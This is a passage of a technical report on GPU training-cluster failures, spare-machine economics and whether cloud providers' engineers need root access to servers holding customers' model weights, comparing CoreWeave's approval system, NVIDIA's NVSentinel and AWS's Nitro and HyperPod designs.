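Delaying the whole job for one minute uses as many GPU-hours as diagnosing a removed 8-GPU server for 8.5 hours. An engineer who kept the job waiting for an hour to debug a fault in place would waste 4,096 GPU-hours, 21 times as many as a full day of diagnosis on the removed server. Root access might instead speed up diagnosis after the server is removed. If it cut that time from 24 hours to four, it would save 160 GPU-hours, or 0.6 percent of the GPU time between failures. Cutting detection time from 15 minutes to one would save 956 GPU-hours.

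Repeated work makes up the largest share of the 3,755 GPU-hours, at 2,048. *SPARe* gives a version of the checkpoint-interval formula that includes restart time. If saving takes 30 seconds and recovery takes 25 minutes, the best interval for this job is about 20 minutes. Switching to it from hourly checkpoints would save about 950 GPU-hours per failure, even if training paused for every save. That is equal to almost five days of diagnosis on an 8-GPU server.

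*SIGMA* reports that automation at Microsoft cut the average time to recover a job from 2.52 hours to about 10 minutes between March and July 2025, saving about 4,800 chip-hours per failure on a 2,048-chip job. The time to return a failed server to use fell from 55.5 to 5 hours by August, assuming that a replacement was immediately available, which saved about 400 chip-hours for an eight-chip server. Part of this improvement came from automating the handover to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The training platform now files a repair ticket with its diagnostic data, and Azure's software takes the host out of service without waiting for a person to verify the fault.

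A 24-hour diagnosis is shorter than the 34.7-hour average in *L4*. Engineers had to analyze logs by hand in 89.9 percent of the failures in that study. Users had typically uploaded these logs with their failure reports, so much of the slow work was reading files, which doesn't require a login to the failed machine.

### When hot spares are worth paying for

Providers with experience of clusters of more than 4,000 GPUs told SemiAnalysis that they keep 2 to 6 percent of their machines as hot spares. Microsoft's cluster had a similar share, with 3.4 percent in reserve. These machines cost money while they sit idle. They pay for themselves if they shorten the average wait after a failure by more than:

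share of machines kept as spares × GPU MTBF ÷ job size

For the 4,096-GPU job, the break-even wait is 7 minutes with a 2 percent pool and 22 minutes with a 6 percent pool. Almost any repair takes longer than either. For a cluster full of 64-GPU jobs, the break-even wait is between 8 and 23 hours, so cold spares can be a reasonable choice. In SemiAnalysis's scenario with jobs of that size, failures wasted less than 1 percent of GPU time at every type of provider.

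A customer who pays for idle spares has already covered part of the cost of slow diagnosis. When a spare replaces a broken machine, the broken machine sits idle instead of the spare, so the number of idle machines stays the same. Adding the cost of the spare pool to the formula for hot spares therefore counts some idle time twice. Slow diagnosis costs the customer nothing extra until the pool runs out, but it increases the number of spares needed.

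*Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of the Delta supercomputer, simulated this effect for an 800-GPU job. The job needed 20 percent extra GPUs when recovery took 40 minutes and 5 percent when it took five minutes. Each simulated GPU had a 1 percent chance of failing each hour, 250 times the rate in the example above, so those percentages would be far too high for the 4,096-GPU job.

### Rack-sized units

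NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, connect 72 GPUs in a single rack through fast NVLink connections. Training software can use the rack as one large unit, often with 64 of its GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, one faulty component can force the operator to take the whole rack out of service.

This makes slow repairs waste much more GPU time. An 8-GPU server would have to be out for almost 20 days to match the 3,755 GPU-hours lost by the whole job. A 64-GPU unit would reach that total in two and a half days, which is less than the three to five days that *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* assumes for hardware repairs.

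The spare pool also has to grow. If each diagnosis takes 24 hours and a failure occurs every 6.1 hours, an average of 3.9 units are out of service. That is 0.8 percent of the job's GPUs if each unit is an 8-GPU server, but 6.1 percent if each unit has 64 GPUs, slightly more than the largest pools that providers reported. The operator would need nine spare units to have enough 99 percent of the time, the standard ByteDance uses. Nine servers add 1.8 percent to the cluster, while nine 64-GPU units add 14 percent. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* finds a similar problem in a simulated cluster of 32,000 GPUs, where a job built from 64-GPU units needs 7.6 percent spares. With 0.1 percent of the GPUs broken, 94 percent of the cluster remains usable.

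These calculations assume that every failure removes a full unit from the job, but this is often avoidable. An NVL72 has 18 trays of four GPUs, and some providers rent out only 16 trays and keep two as spares. A fault confined to one tray then doesn't have to remove the other 60 GPUs from the job, though the provider sets aside 11 percent of the rack. Software can also let a unit continue with its remaining GPUs and do proportionally less work. In simulations, training with this method slowed by at most 3 percent even with many failures, and by less than 1 percent if the rack could supply extra power to the healthy GPUs.

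Root access would speed up only part of a rack repair. To find a faulty component, staff look at which links have failed. If all the links on one tray are down, the problem is probably the tray or its slot, and a technician can swap two trays to see whether the fault moves. After replacing the backplane, the wiring that connects the trays, staff have to align connectors, install matching firmware, calibrate the links and run stress tests. Providers told SemiAnalysis that this takes nine hours to several days.

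### SemiAnalysis's estimated losses

Nanos and colleagues applied the model to a 4,096-GPU job on a cluster of 5,184 GB300 GPUs. They compared three composite providers. The "gold tier" combines Nebius, Fluidstack and Crusoe, and the "silver tier" combines nine other companies, including Lambda and Together. The hyperscaler combines Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

| | Gold tier | Hyperscaler | Silver tier |
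|---|---|---|---|
| GPU MTBF | 25,000 hours | 25,000 hours | 15,000 hours |
| Time to identify a failure | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Time to repair or replace a machine | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Recovery software | TorchPass, which moves work to idle spares | Amazon's checkpointless training, which keeps extra copies of the model's state | Restart from a checkpoint on a hot spare |
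| Added cost | 0.62% of GPUs kept idle | 5% slowdown from extra memory use | None |
| Estimated loss | 6.14% | 10.53% | 20.91% |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of software. The formula reproduces the gold-tier and hyperscaler figures if switching to a spare takes five minutes. Both then lose 5.5 percent to failures, and the assumed slowdown explains nearly all of the gap between them. The silver-tier figure fits the formula if each failure stops or sets back the job by 45 minutes, but an hour to identify the failure and 15 minutes to restart total 75 minutes. With those inputs, the loss would be at least 34.6 percent.

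In the model, the provider replaces a machine within an hour, so repair time contributes less than half a percentage point to each estimate. If diagnosing a 64-GPU unit took 24 hours, the gold tier's loss would rise by about six percentage points, which would double it.

SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, an online version of the model, has given quite different results with other inputs: 13.52 percent for both the gold tier and the hyperscaler, and 28.35 percent for the silver tier. The calculator also counts every failure on all 5,184 GPUs, or one every 4.8 hours, as an interruption to the 4,096-GPU job, which overstates the job's interruptions by about a quarter.

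The table shows the basis for the main inputs.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| GPU MTBF of 15,000 or 25,000 hours | Assumed from SemiAnalysis's tests and interviews; Meta's published rates range from 29,500 to 83,500 hours |
| Detection in 15 minutes or 1 hour | Assumed on the same basis; ByteDance detected many faults in seconds |
| Restart in 10 or 15 minutes | Assumed; Microsoft measured about 10 minutes for the entire recovery |
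| Spare pools of 2 to 6 percent | Reported by providers |
| 5 percent slowdown from Amazon's software | Assumed |
| 24-hour diagnosis | Chosen for the example; *L4* measured an average of 34.7 hours |

SemiAnalysis tested TorchPass on eight servers and Amazon's software on four, and the second test confirmed Amazon's claim of recovery in under two minutes. Both tests were too small to show much about a job on 4,096 GPUs. The firm plans to collect failure data from customers. A longer mean time between failures would reduce all the losses, but it wouldn't change the ratio between the loss from an hour when the whole job waits and the loss from an hour spent diagnosing a removed server.

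SemiAnalysis also has a commercial link to Nebius, one of the companies it rates. Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* says that the company commissioned SemiAnalysis to model the same three types of workload, and that Nebius had the lowest cost in each. There is therefore more reason to be cautious about the ranking of providers than about the formulas, which anyone can check.

### When many machines share a defect

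Swapping in a hot spare achieves nothing if the spare has the same defect, which can happen when the fault is in firmware or a common component. Early GB200 racks had a firmware bug that made NVLink connections lose synchronization over time. SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA released a fix six to seven months after it began shipping one version of the system. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that operators also lacked good tools for diagnosing backplane faults during that period.

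A burst of failures can exhaust the spare pool even if the spares are healthy. A 2 percent pool for the 4,096-GPU job contains ten 8-GPU servers. If the failure rate tripled and each diagnosis still took 24 hours, about 12 servers would be out of service on average. Once the last spare is gone, the job has to wait or continue with fewer GPUs. Each hour of waiting wastes 4,096 GPU-hours, and the strongest economic argument for letting engineers log in is that faster diagnosis reduces this waste.

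Finding a shared cause can also prevent later failures, a benefit the formulas leave out. Preventing one interruption saves 3,755 GPU-hours, enough to justify keeping an 8-GPU server out of service for almost 20 days to diagnose it. But engineers can often study a shared defect on any affected machine, including one that holds no customer data.

*From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes such a defect in Meta's general server fleet. Servers with Meta's new network card were dropping packets, and engineers first suspected the card. They eventually found that a power-saving feature of the main processor was stalling data transfers for 50 to 70 microseconds, but the card's buffer filled in about 30. Another server of the same design would have had the same problem. They found the cause by changing firmware settings and comparing data from different card models.

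For earlier network cards, Meta's engineers logged in to servers one at a time to read error counters, which did not scale. Software now collects the counters every five minutes from the server and the network switch, and saves diagnostic logs before anyone erases a server or replaces its card. Even after engineers have written a fix, Meta's standard maintenance system needs about 60 days at best to install new network-card firmware on 90 percent of the fleet. Meta built a separate tool to send urgent updates directly to the affected servers.

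## GPU rental companies and the access their staff keep

Neoclouds, cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, repair servers that hold their customers' models, whereas Meta and ByteDance repair servers that hold their own. Any root access a neocloud's staff keep may therefore expose other companies' weights. CoreWeave, a neocloud whose customers include OpenAI and Meta, documents its automated maintenance and the conditions under which its engineers log in.

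### How CoreWeave tests and replaces servers

At CoreWeave, a new server passes through several states before a customer can use it. Other states cover servers that fail.

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Onboard | A technician checks the cabling, power and components |
| Zap | Software upgrades the firmware of the GPUs, BMC and other parts, which takes one to two hours |
| Seatrial | The server runs while software watches for hardware and network alerts |
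| Test | Software stress-tests the GPUs, network and storage for 24 hours |
| Ready | The server waits in a pool of tested spares |
| Production | A customer uses the server while software monitors it |
| Fail | A server that failed before entering service stays parked until staff investigate |
| Triage | A server that developed a problem in service waits for a decision on repair |
| Debug | The server undergoes in-depth troubleshooting |
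| RMA | The server goes back to the vendor for repair |

Replacements come from the Ready pool. A repaired server must pass the tests again before rejoining the pool, and the full set of tests takes about 48 hours.

The checks on a server in service depend on whether it is busy. CoreWeave runs active tests every hour on idle servers. Each test uses all the server's GPUs for 20 to 30 minutes and normally stops at once if a customer's job needs them. On busy servers, software instead passively monitors logs and readings from the operating system and the BMC. A long training job therefore keeps active tests off its servers until it ends, and monitoring misses some faults that those tests would catch. A customer could reduce this risk by swapping some servers for tested spares whenever the job has to restart anyway.

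CoreWeave's software reboots a server within the customer's cluster if that should fix the fault, as with a locked-up kernel or a GPU that needs a reset. Otherwise, it removes the server for triage and delivers a replacement. When the severity is uncertain, the software blocks new work and usually waits for the current job to finish. When it has confirmed a hardware fault or severe overheating, it acts immediately, because the job is already failing or running on broken hardware.

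If a customer's program keeps crashing and restarting on a faulty server, the software counts the server as busy and postpones the repair until the customer deletes the program or marks it as safe to interrupt. A rebooted server returns to service without waiting for an active test, so an intermittent fault may come back during the next job.

A removed server can leave a gap of 20 to 40 minutes unless the customer has asked for replacements to arrive in advance. A 4,096-GPU job that waited that long would waste about 1,400 to 2,700 GPU-hours, so it needs spares already in the cluster. CoreWeave says its systems often resolve problems before they affect customers, but its documentation includes no figures to support this.

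### When CoreWeave's engineers log in

Staff take over when the automation can't fix a problem. Engineers investigate servers in the Fail state, and technicians receive a ticket when the network's cabling differs from the plan. The network team also manually inspects the InfiniBand network that connects the servers every week to catch rare faults that automation might miss. Much of this work involves network equipment or servers that no customer is using.

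However, engineers sometimes log in to a server that is still in a customer's cluster. CoreWeave's *Support access management* gives two example reasons: low-level network diagnostics and problems with the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each server. The engineers typically use an account that can run commands as root, so they could also read model weights.

CoreWeave says its employees have no standing access to customer environments and must request it for a limited time. In March 2026, it introduced an optional feature that lets customers decide on each request:

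1. An engineer submits a request that states the reason and the access needed.
2. The customer has two hours to approve or deny it. If nobody answers, the request expires.
3. Approved access ends automatically after eight hours.
4. The system records the commands the engineer runs. The customer can ask for this record, which takes up to 24 hours to arrive.

CoreWeave's approval system limits how often engineers have root, but not what they can do with it. At 10 gigabits per second, an engineer could copy the 810 GB of weights in the largest Llama 3 model in 11 minutes if nothing restricted outgoing traffic. The record might reveal the theft, but only afterward. If the approval system is down and CoreWeave needs immediate access, it asks for written approval by Slack or email.

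When a request expires, CoreWeave may submit another or try to solve the problem without logging in. The documentation doesn't include figures for how often engineers request access to a physical server, or how often they solve problems without it. Those figures would be better evidence of whether root access is necessary than any description of the automation.

### NVSentinel

NVIDIA has released open-source software that any operator can use to automate similar work on a Kubernetes cluster. NVIDIA's *Automate Kubernetes AI Cluster Health with NVSentinel* describes how it responds to a fault:

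1. Monitoring programs collect GPU health data from DCGM, error messages from the kernel log and, where available, maintenance notices from the cloud provider.
2. An analysis program applies rules like those in an engineer's troubleshooting guide. It might only log a single correctable memory error, but repeated uncorrectable errors lead to quarantine.
3. To quarantine a server, NVSentinel tells the scheduler to send it no new work. It can then drain the server by removing the work already there.
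4. NVSentinel calls a separate repair system, which resets the server, for example by rebooting it, or reinstalls its software.
5. If the server is healthy again, NVSentinel lets the scheduler use it.

Operators can turn on monitoring alone, add quarantine and draining, or automate the whole sequence, including repair. Repair matters most for access because the program that does it must be able to reboot or reinstall the server, but an engineer can start that program without a root shell.

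In NVIDIA's example, one server in a 64-GPU job reports repeated double-bit memory errors. NVSentinel removes the server, and NVIDIA says the job continues with minimal disruption. A synchronous job would still have to stop and restart from a checkpoint unless it used fault-tolerant software. The main benefit is that nobody has to find the bad server first.

NVIDIA says its own teams used NVSentinel to find and isolate GPU failures in minutes instead of hours, but it gives no detailed results. It also described the software as experimental and advised against using it in production. NVSentinel's rules handle only faults that someone already understands, and NVIDIA acknowledges that correct diagnosis still requires deep expertise.

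### One key for every server

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. On one cluster, the testers could log in to the GPU servers as root. The provider confirmed that it had set up shared root access across the cluster and that its own infrastructure key allowed login to every server without a password (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*).

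Anyone who obtained that key could have read the memory of every server in the cluster. If several employees use the same key, the login record may not show which of them connected, and the provider can't withdraw one person's access without replacing the key for everyone. CoreWeave's system of individual requests avoids both problems, even when the engineer gets the same root privileges.

The provider said a network security setting was missing because the cluster had not completed commissioning. The root key may therefore not reflect how the provider runs clusters for paying customers. Nanos and colleagues don't say who could use the key, and they report no misuse.

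The article gives examples but not the number of providers that had each problem, so it doesn't show how common shared root keys are. The testers reported their findings to all the providers, which either confirmed in writing that they had fixed the problems or let SemiAnalysis verify the fixes.

In the worst case, the provider ran several customers' work on shared servers with software more than two years out of date. The testers were able to run code in a second customer account, which the provider had set up for the demonstration. Keeping employees off the hosts would not have protected customers from each other.

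### How maintenance channels become exposures

A provider whose engineers rarely log in depends more on its other maintenance channels, which include BMCs, network cards and monitoring dashboards. These channels can also expose customers if the provider configures them badly.

**BMC networks.** A BMC can do more than control power. NVIDIA's *Out-of-Band Management* describes a remote console that shows the server's screen and accepts commands while the server starts up. If a provider puts all its BMCs on one open network, a customer may be able to reach the BMC of another customer's server. SemiAnalysis found providers that had left these networks open.

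CoreWeave separates the channels more strictly. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *CoreWeave* that the company blocks direct communication between a server's operating system and its BMC, and between BMCs. Very large customers can reach the BMCs of their own servers through a controlled gateway.

**Network cards.** Many GPU servers contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system, which providers use to keep customers' traffic apart. By default, NVIDIA's BlueField cards accept changes from the host's administrator. On bare metal that administrator is often the tenant, who could then tamper with the card. Reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't undo changes to the card, so one tenant's changes could affect the next customer.

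NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks the host from the GPU's management functions. In early tests at a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where the management connection was still open. They recommend that providers also reinstall the GPU's software between customers.

**Dashboards.** One provider gave each customer a dashboard that was supposed to show only its own servers. The restriction applied only to the display, and the access key behind it could retrieve logs and measurements for every customer, including banks, telecommunications companies and a national intelligence agency. The data covered GPU use, project names and network equipment, and the article doesn't report that it included model weights. A competitor could still use the data to learn how much a company was training, and an attacker could use it to choose a target.

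Sharing health data is the main alternative to letting engineers log in, so dashboards need particular care. An operator that replaces root shells with monitoring should enforce the separation between customers where the data is stored, and should need a customer's permission to read sensitive logs.

### What a provider can do without logging in

Nanos and colleagues say that frontier AI developers rent bare metal and generally limit the provider to read-only access to its own systems. They don't name the developers or quote any contracts, but one published contract describes a similar arrangement.

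CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal servers and makes OpenAI solely responsible for the software environment it runs on them. CoreWeave may not access the data in that environment unless the law requires it. It may collect statistics such as uptime and error rates if they don't reveal OpenAI's data. CoreWeave also supplies technicians, called "smarthands", who make repairs in the data center.

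These terms limit what CoreWeave may do, but they don't establish whether its engineers have accounts on the servers. The published copy leaves out the security and maintenance exhibits, which may address this. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from the same year, is less strict. It lets CoreWeave access customer data when necessary to provide the service, which covers managed products as well as infrastructure.

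The table compares a managed CoreWeave cluster with a typical bare-metal arrangement.

| Task | Managed cluster | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the operating system and drivers | Provider | Tenant |
| Test GPUs while the cluster is in service | Provider | Tenant |
| Decide when to remove a server | Provider's software | Mainly the tenant |
| Control power and read the BMC | Provider | Provider, sometimes shared with the tenant |
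| Check network cabling and layout | Provider | Provider |
| Replace parts and return them to the manufacturer | Provider | Provider |

Even without an account on the server, the provider can restart it, read its temperatures and hardware error records, and replace parts. NVIDIA designed its provisioning software, NCX Infra Controller, around this arrangement. The software treats a bare-metal server as untrustworthy, monitors it only from outside the operating system, and doesn't require the tenant to use a particular operating system.

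On servers outside its managed clusters, CoreWeave also checks the network cabling, watches for links that drop out and tests connectivity by hand every week. Its software doesn't automatically remove a server when it detects a bad link. A bare-metal tenant can instead ask CoreWeave through an API to take a server away for triage, so the two companies' software could handle the exchange without anyone logging in.

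For other changes, customers still have to ask the provider's staff. DigitalOcean, for example, has bare-metal customers submit a support ticket to change settings in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. Some of these changes require DigitalOcean to set up the server again from scratch.

The tenant takes over most of the diagnostic work. It has to read Xid messages, run DCGM tests on idle GPUs, decide when to use a spare and save the logs before erasing a server. A frontier developer can employ engineers to do this around the clock. The tenant also has to encrypt its drives, because the provider still controls the BMC.

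### The case for keeping access

Many customers want the provider's engineers to solve problems for them. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 140 users of GPU clouds, and its criteria for rating providers include 24-hour support and a response within 15 minutes. Customers who rent bare metal also want help, and CoreWeave has advertised for support engineers to diagnose their problems.

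Small customers may have nobody who can interpret a hardware error at night, and they may also struggle to supervise the provider. A customer that uses CoreWeave's approval feature must watch for requests at all times, and CoreWeave recommends having approvers in several time zones. Time spent waiting for approval doesn't count as downtime under CoreWeave's service guarantee. A company with a few engineers could reasonably prefer to let CoreWeave decide when to log in.

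This is good evidence that customers want expert help, but weaker evidence that the experts need root. An engineer can often read the monitoring data and tell the customer which test to run. A small customer that wants more help can grant the provider access to its own servers, but that is no reason for the provider to keep root on other customers' servers.

New hardware provides a stronger argument for host access. According to Nanos and colleagues, standard DCGM monitoring omits some temperature sensors that can reveal subtle faults, such as deteriorating thermal paste. CoreWeave wrote its own software to collect those readings. For NVIDIA's rack-sized systems, it also built software that compares errors across the network. If several trays connected to the same switch port report errors, the software identifies the switch as the cause. If an error follows a tray to a new position, it identifies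 the tray or its cables as the cause.

CoreWeave developed these rules over months of operating the new racks, which other providers have also found difficult to run. Before such rules exist, someone has to investigate the first failures by hand, and root access may help. But in CoreWeave's case, this led to better monitoring, which reduces the need for later logins.

Much of the early investigation can also happen before a customer loads a model. Some faults appear only when GPUs and their connections heat up and expand together, so tests on single servers miss them. Crusoe, another neocloud, runs training jobs across several servers before it hands over a cluster. Its engineers can have root during these tests without exposing anyone's weights. Faults that appear only after months of use, or only with a customer's own software, are harder to study this way.

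Providers also need evidence when they return faulty parts to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's log-collection script must run as root, so a provider without privileged access could have trouble supporting its claim for a replacement.

However, a program can run that script, and further tests can wait until the server has left the customer's cluster. CoreWeave returns servers to vendors only after they have left the cluster. On bare metal, the tenant can collect the logs itself and remove confidential details before passing them on. If the tenant erases the server without saving the logs, the provider may have a GPU that passes every test and no record of the failure to show the manufacturer.

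## Amazon's servers that no employee can log in to

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, goes further than CoreWeave's time-limited logins. AWS says none of its staff, including engineers with the highest privileges, can log in to the physical servers behind EC2, its service for renting virtual machines or whole servers (both called "instances"). The restriction comes from the Nitro System, a combination of hardware and software that AWS launched in 2017 and has used for every new type of instance since early 2018.

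### How Nitro replaces a login

On an ordinary server, the operator's management software runs on the same processors as the customer's work, and an engineer can log in. Amazon's Nitro System moves most of that software to separate hardware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes its main parts.

| Part | What it does | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Cards | Small separate computers that handle networking, storage and management | They hold storage encryption keys in memory that neither staff nor customers can read |
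| Nitro Controller | The main card, and the server's only link to AWS's management network | It accepts a fixed set of authenticated commands and logs every one |
| Nitro Security Chip | Controls when the main board starts and what firmware it uses | It stops the main processors from changing firmware, even if the customer has root |
| Nitro Hypervisor | Divides processors and memory among virtual machines and assigns GPUs to them | It has no shell, network software or general-purpose file system |

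An engineer who wants to restart a virtual machine sends a request to EC2's management service. The service passes a command to the Nitro Controller, which checks that the sender is allowed to use it and forwards it to the hypervisor over a private channel. On bare metal there is no hypervisor, so the Controller acts through the BMC and the Security Chip. None of the available commands opens a shell or returns customer data. Liguori, a senior AWS engineer, writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the system has no equivalent of a root user.

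The components also never open outgoing connections. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, even logs and measurements leave the server only when the management service requests them. AWS treats any attempt by a component to open an outgoing connection as a sign of a bug or a break-in and raises an alarm.

A modified hypervisor could still read customers' memory. To protect against this, Nitro servers run only signed software from an automated deployment service, and no employee can install code on them directly. Customers therefore have to trust AWS's process for reviewing and signing software, but not each engineer who maintains the servers.

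### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022, AWS commissioned NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the firm's report, concluded that the design fully supported seven claims:

1. Staff cannot log in to the host.
2. Management commands cannot reach customer content on the host.
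3. Staff cannot read customer content on an instance's local storage or on encrypted network drives.
4. Staff cannot read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every management command requires authentication and authorization.
6. AWS logs all access to these commands.
7. Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorized deployment service.

The design has no break-glass procedure for giving staff access in an emergency. Quotas also limit how many machines one employee can affect in a given period. A malicious employee could still disrupt some servers, but Redford and Kuan compare the likely damage to a small hardware failure.

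NCC Group based its review on internal documents and interviews with AWS engineers. It did no hands-on testing, and it excluded the hypervisor's code, the Nitro Cards, their firmware and the physical security of the data centers. Redford and Kuan say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches the design. The report is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to work without logins, but much weaker evidence that the finished system contains no flaw an insider could use.

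Customers can also weaken the protection by storing checkpoints on unencrypted network drives, which EC2 still offers and the third claim doesn't cover.

None of the seven claims mentions GPUs. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, extends the promise of confidentiality to AI accelerators, including GPUs, and says AWS has written the restrictions on its staff into its service terms. Wilson also describes a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. AWS has proved, in 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics, that virtual machines cannot leak data to one another under this component. That proof addresses attacks by other customers. The public evidence that staff cannot read a GPU's memory is still AWS's own description and its contract.

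### The cost of giving up in-place debugging

AWS acknowledges that, in rare cases, this design prevents its staff from debugging a subtle problem in place. If the customer asks, they work together to reproduce the problem on separate Nitro hardware that AWS keeps for debugging. AWS calls this less convenient and says it must therefore test its systems more thoroughly before release. It doesn't say how often such cases occur or how long they take.

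Nitro also rules out some options short of a full login. According to Redford and Kuan, staff cannot give a single instance its own patch or software version. An engineer therefore can't install a version with extra logging on one suspect server and wait for the fault to return.

Reproducing a problem on another server should work well for software bugs and design defects, such as the dropped network packets at Meta, because servers of the same model share them. It works badly when the fault is in one particular GPU. In Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, seven of roughly 4,000 hosts caused all the numerical interruptions. A debugging server picked at random from that cluster would have had less than a 0.2 percent chance of being one of the seven, and even then its defect might have differed from the one under investigation.

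AWS would have to test the original hardware instead. Redford and Kuan write that nobody can simply move a Nitro component between production and non-production environments, but that it can return to its original secure state and then take on either identity. AWS might therefore be able to wipe a suspect server and bring it back as a test machine, but Redford and Kuan don't say whether it does. A technician could also move only the GPU to a debugging server, but the change in cooling, power supply and connectors might make a marginal fault disappear. Either way, AWS would no longer have the customer's workload, which may be the only thing that triggers the fault.

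The lack of a host login probably doesn't make silent data corruption much harder to find, since ByteDance's defective GPUs looked normal from the host. An EC2 customer can replay its own training job inside its instances, as long as it keeps the suspect machine.

The lack of login access is likely to be a bigger problem when one server has an intermittent fault outside the instance, such as a bad PCIe connection or a faulty Nitro Card. The customer can't see that layer, and AWS has only the measurements its software already collects. If these don't reveal the cause, engineers would have to add a new measurement to the standard software, release it and wait for the fault to recur. AWS can avoid the delay by retiring the server or replacing several parts at once. The customer's job can continue on another machine, but AWS may never learn what caused the fault.

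### Following a GPU fault through EC2

AWS gives the virtual machine direct control of its GPUs, so NVIDIA's driver runs inside the customer's instance. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot Xid errors on my NVIDIA GPU-accelerated EC2 Linux* explains what customers should do when the driver reports a fault. If a GPU falls off the bus (Xid 79), the sequence is:

1. The driver writes the Xid message to the system log inside the instance.
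2. The customer reboots the instance.
3. If the fault persists, the customer stops the instance and starts it again, which moves it to a different host.
4. If errors continue, the customer opens a support case and attaches the output of NVIDIA's log-collection script, which it runs as root inside the instance.

If a memory error requires a reset, the customer can reset the GPU with a single command. The guide covers three families of smaller GPU instances, but AWS gives customers direct control of the GPUs in every family.

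This arrangement splits the evidence between the two sides.

| Evidence | AWS, without the customer's help | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware errors and logs recorded outside the instance | Yes | Only what AWS passes on |
| Power control and BMC | Yes, through fixed commands | No |
| Xid messages and GPU error counters | No, unless monitoring software sends them | Yes |
| Stack traces, progress of collectives, training loss | No | Yes |
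| Network switches | Yes | No |

The customer has most of what it needs to diagnose a GPU but lacks some evidence about the host and the network. The customer gives up the faulty machine in step 3, so it should save the machine's logs and finish any tests first.

AWS says it runs regular diagnostics and automatically replaces unhealthy GPUs. It doesn't describe those tests or say what happens when a GPU that a customer has abandoned passes them. Given how many silently faulty GPUs passed the standard diagnostics at ByteDance, some faulty GPUs could return to service with another customer.

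### Automatic recovery with HyperPod

SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's managed service for training clusters, automates much of this work. AWS's *Health Monitoring System* describes a monitoring program inside each server and a set of monitors outside it. The program inside the server checks for alerts from DCGM, errors from NVIDIA's status tool, missing GPUs and problems in EC2's own logs. HyperPod also searches the kernel log for Xid messages, according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod Resiliency Overview*. These programs combine the two kinds of evidence in the table above without anyone logging in.

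When HyperPod detects a fault, it labels the server with the type and reason, stops the scheduler from sending it new work, and keeps a record of up to 20 faults. It then reboots or replaces the server, unless the customer has turned off automatic recovery. On clusters that use the Slurm scheduler, AWS's *Automatic node recovery and auto-resume* says the replacement happens once all jobs on the server have exited. A job can then restart from its last checkpoint. A job that hangs could hold up the replacement, so the training software needs its own time limit.

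The customer also has to configure its software to use the recovered machine. Ray, a framework for running programs on many servers, doesn't retry a failed training run by default. AWS's *Automatic node recovery with Ray* warns that one fault can therefore end the run even if HyperPod repairs the cluster. AWS's example allows 20 retries.

AWS supplies HyperPod's monitoring program, which runs inside the instance, on the customer's side of the barrier that Nitro creates, so a HyperPod customer has to trust that program as well as Nitro. AWS lists EC2 and its managed Kubernetes service, but not SageMaker, among the services designed to give staff no technical means of reaching customer data. AWS says staff sometimes need access to internal systems that may hold customer data to fix a problem, subject to extra controls. This doesn't mean that they can log in to HyperPod servers. But a customer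 that wants to rely only on Nitro's restrictions could rent plain EC2 instances and run its own monitoring.

### Who runs the deep tests

HyperPod's background checks are light enough to run during training. Its deep health checks put the hardware under load and need servers that aren't busy with a job. AWS's *Deep health checks* lists three kinds:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Instance stress | GPUs and their memory, using DCGM's most thorough level, plus NVLink and the network card |
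| Instance connectivity | Speed of collectives between servers |
| Training validation | A short training run on each server, then across several |

HyperPod runs deep checks when a customer creates or updates a cluster. Since April 2026, customers have also been able to start them at any time on servers they choose (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports on-demand deep health checks*, 2026). AWS wrote the tests, but the customer decides when to take a server out of use to run them.

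*Amazon Web Services (AWS)*, a SemiAnalysis review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, found that deep checks could take 60 to 120 minutes and recommended turning them off when a cluster has to grow quickly. Testing all 4,096 GPUs of a large job for that long would use about 4,100 to 8,200 GPU-hours, more than the 3,755 lost to a single failure in the earlier example. Customers would do better to test spares and suspect servers while the job runs on other machines.

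Only the training validation check is aimed at wrong results during actual training. It rejects a server if the loss becomes infinite or an invalid number, if the loss rises too far above its starting level, or if the run takes too long. A GPU that makes small or rare errors could pass this check, which is less strict than ByteDance's bit-for-bit comparison.

When the automation misses a fault, the customer's engineers take over. Since November 2025, they have been able to reboot or replace servers through an API (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports programmatic node reboot and replacement*, 2025). A later update lets them open a session on any server from AWS's website. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports node actions from the console* (2026) says that customers often need to connect to servers for troubleshooting, and that "undetectable hardware degradation" may require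 manual intervention.

On AWS, the tenant's staff therefore still debug in place, inside the tenant's own instance. They already have access to the model, so their root access doesn't expose it to anyone new. As on bare metal, the tenant needs its own experts. AWS says its support staff have no access to customer data, so they depend on what the customer sends them.

### How quickly HyperPod recovers

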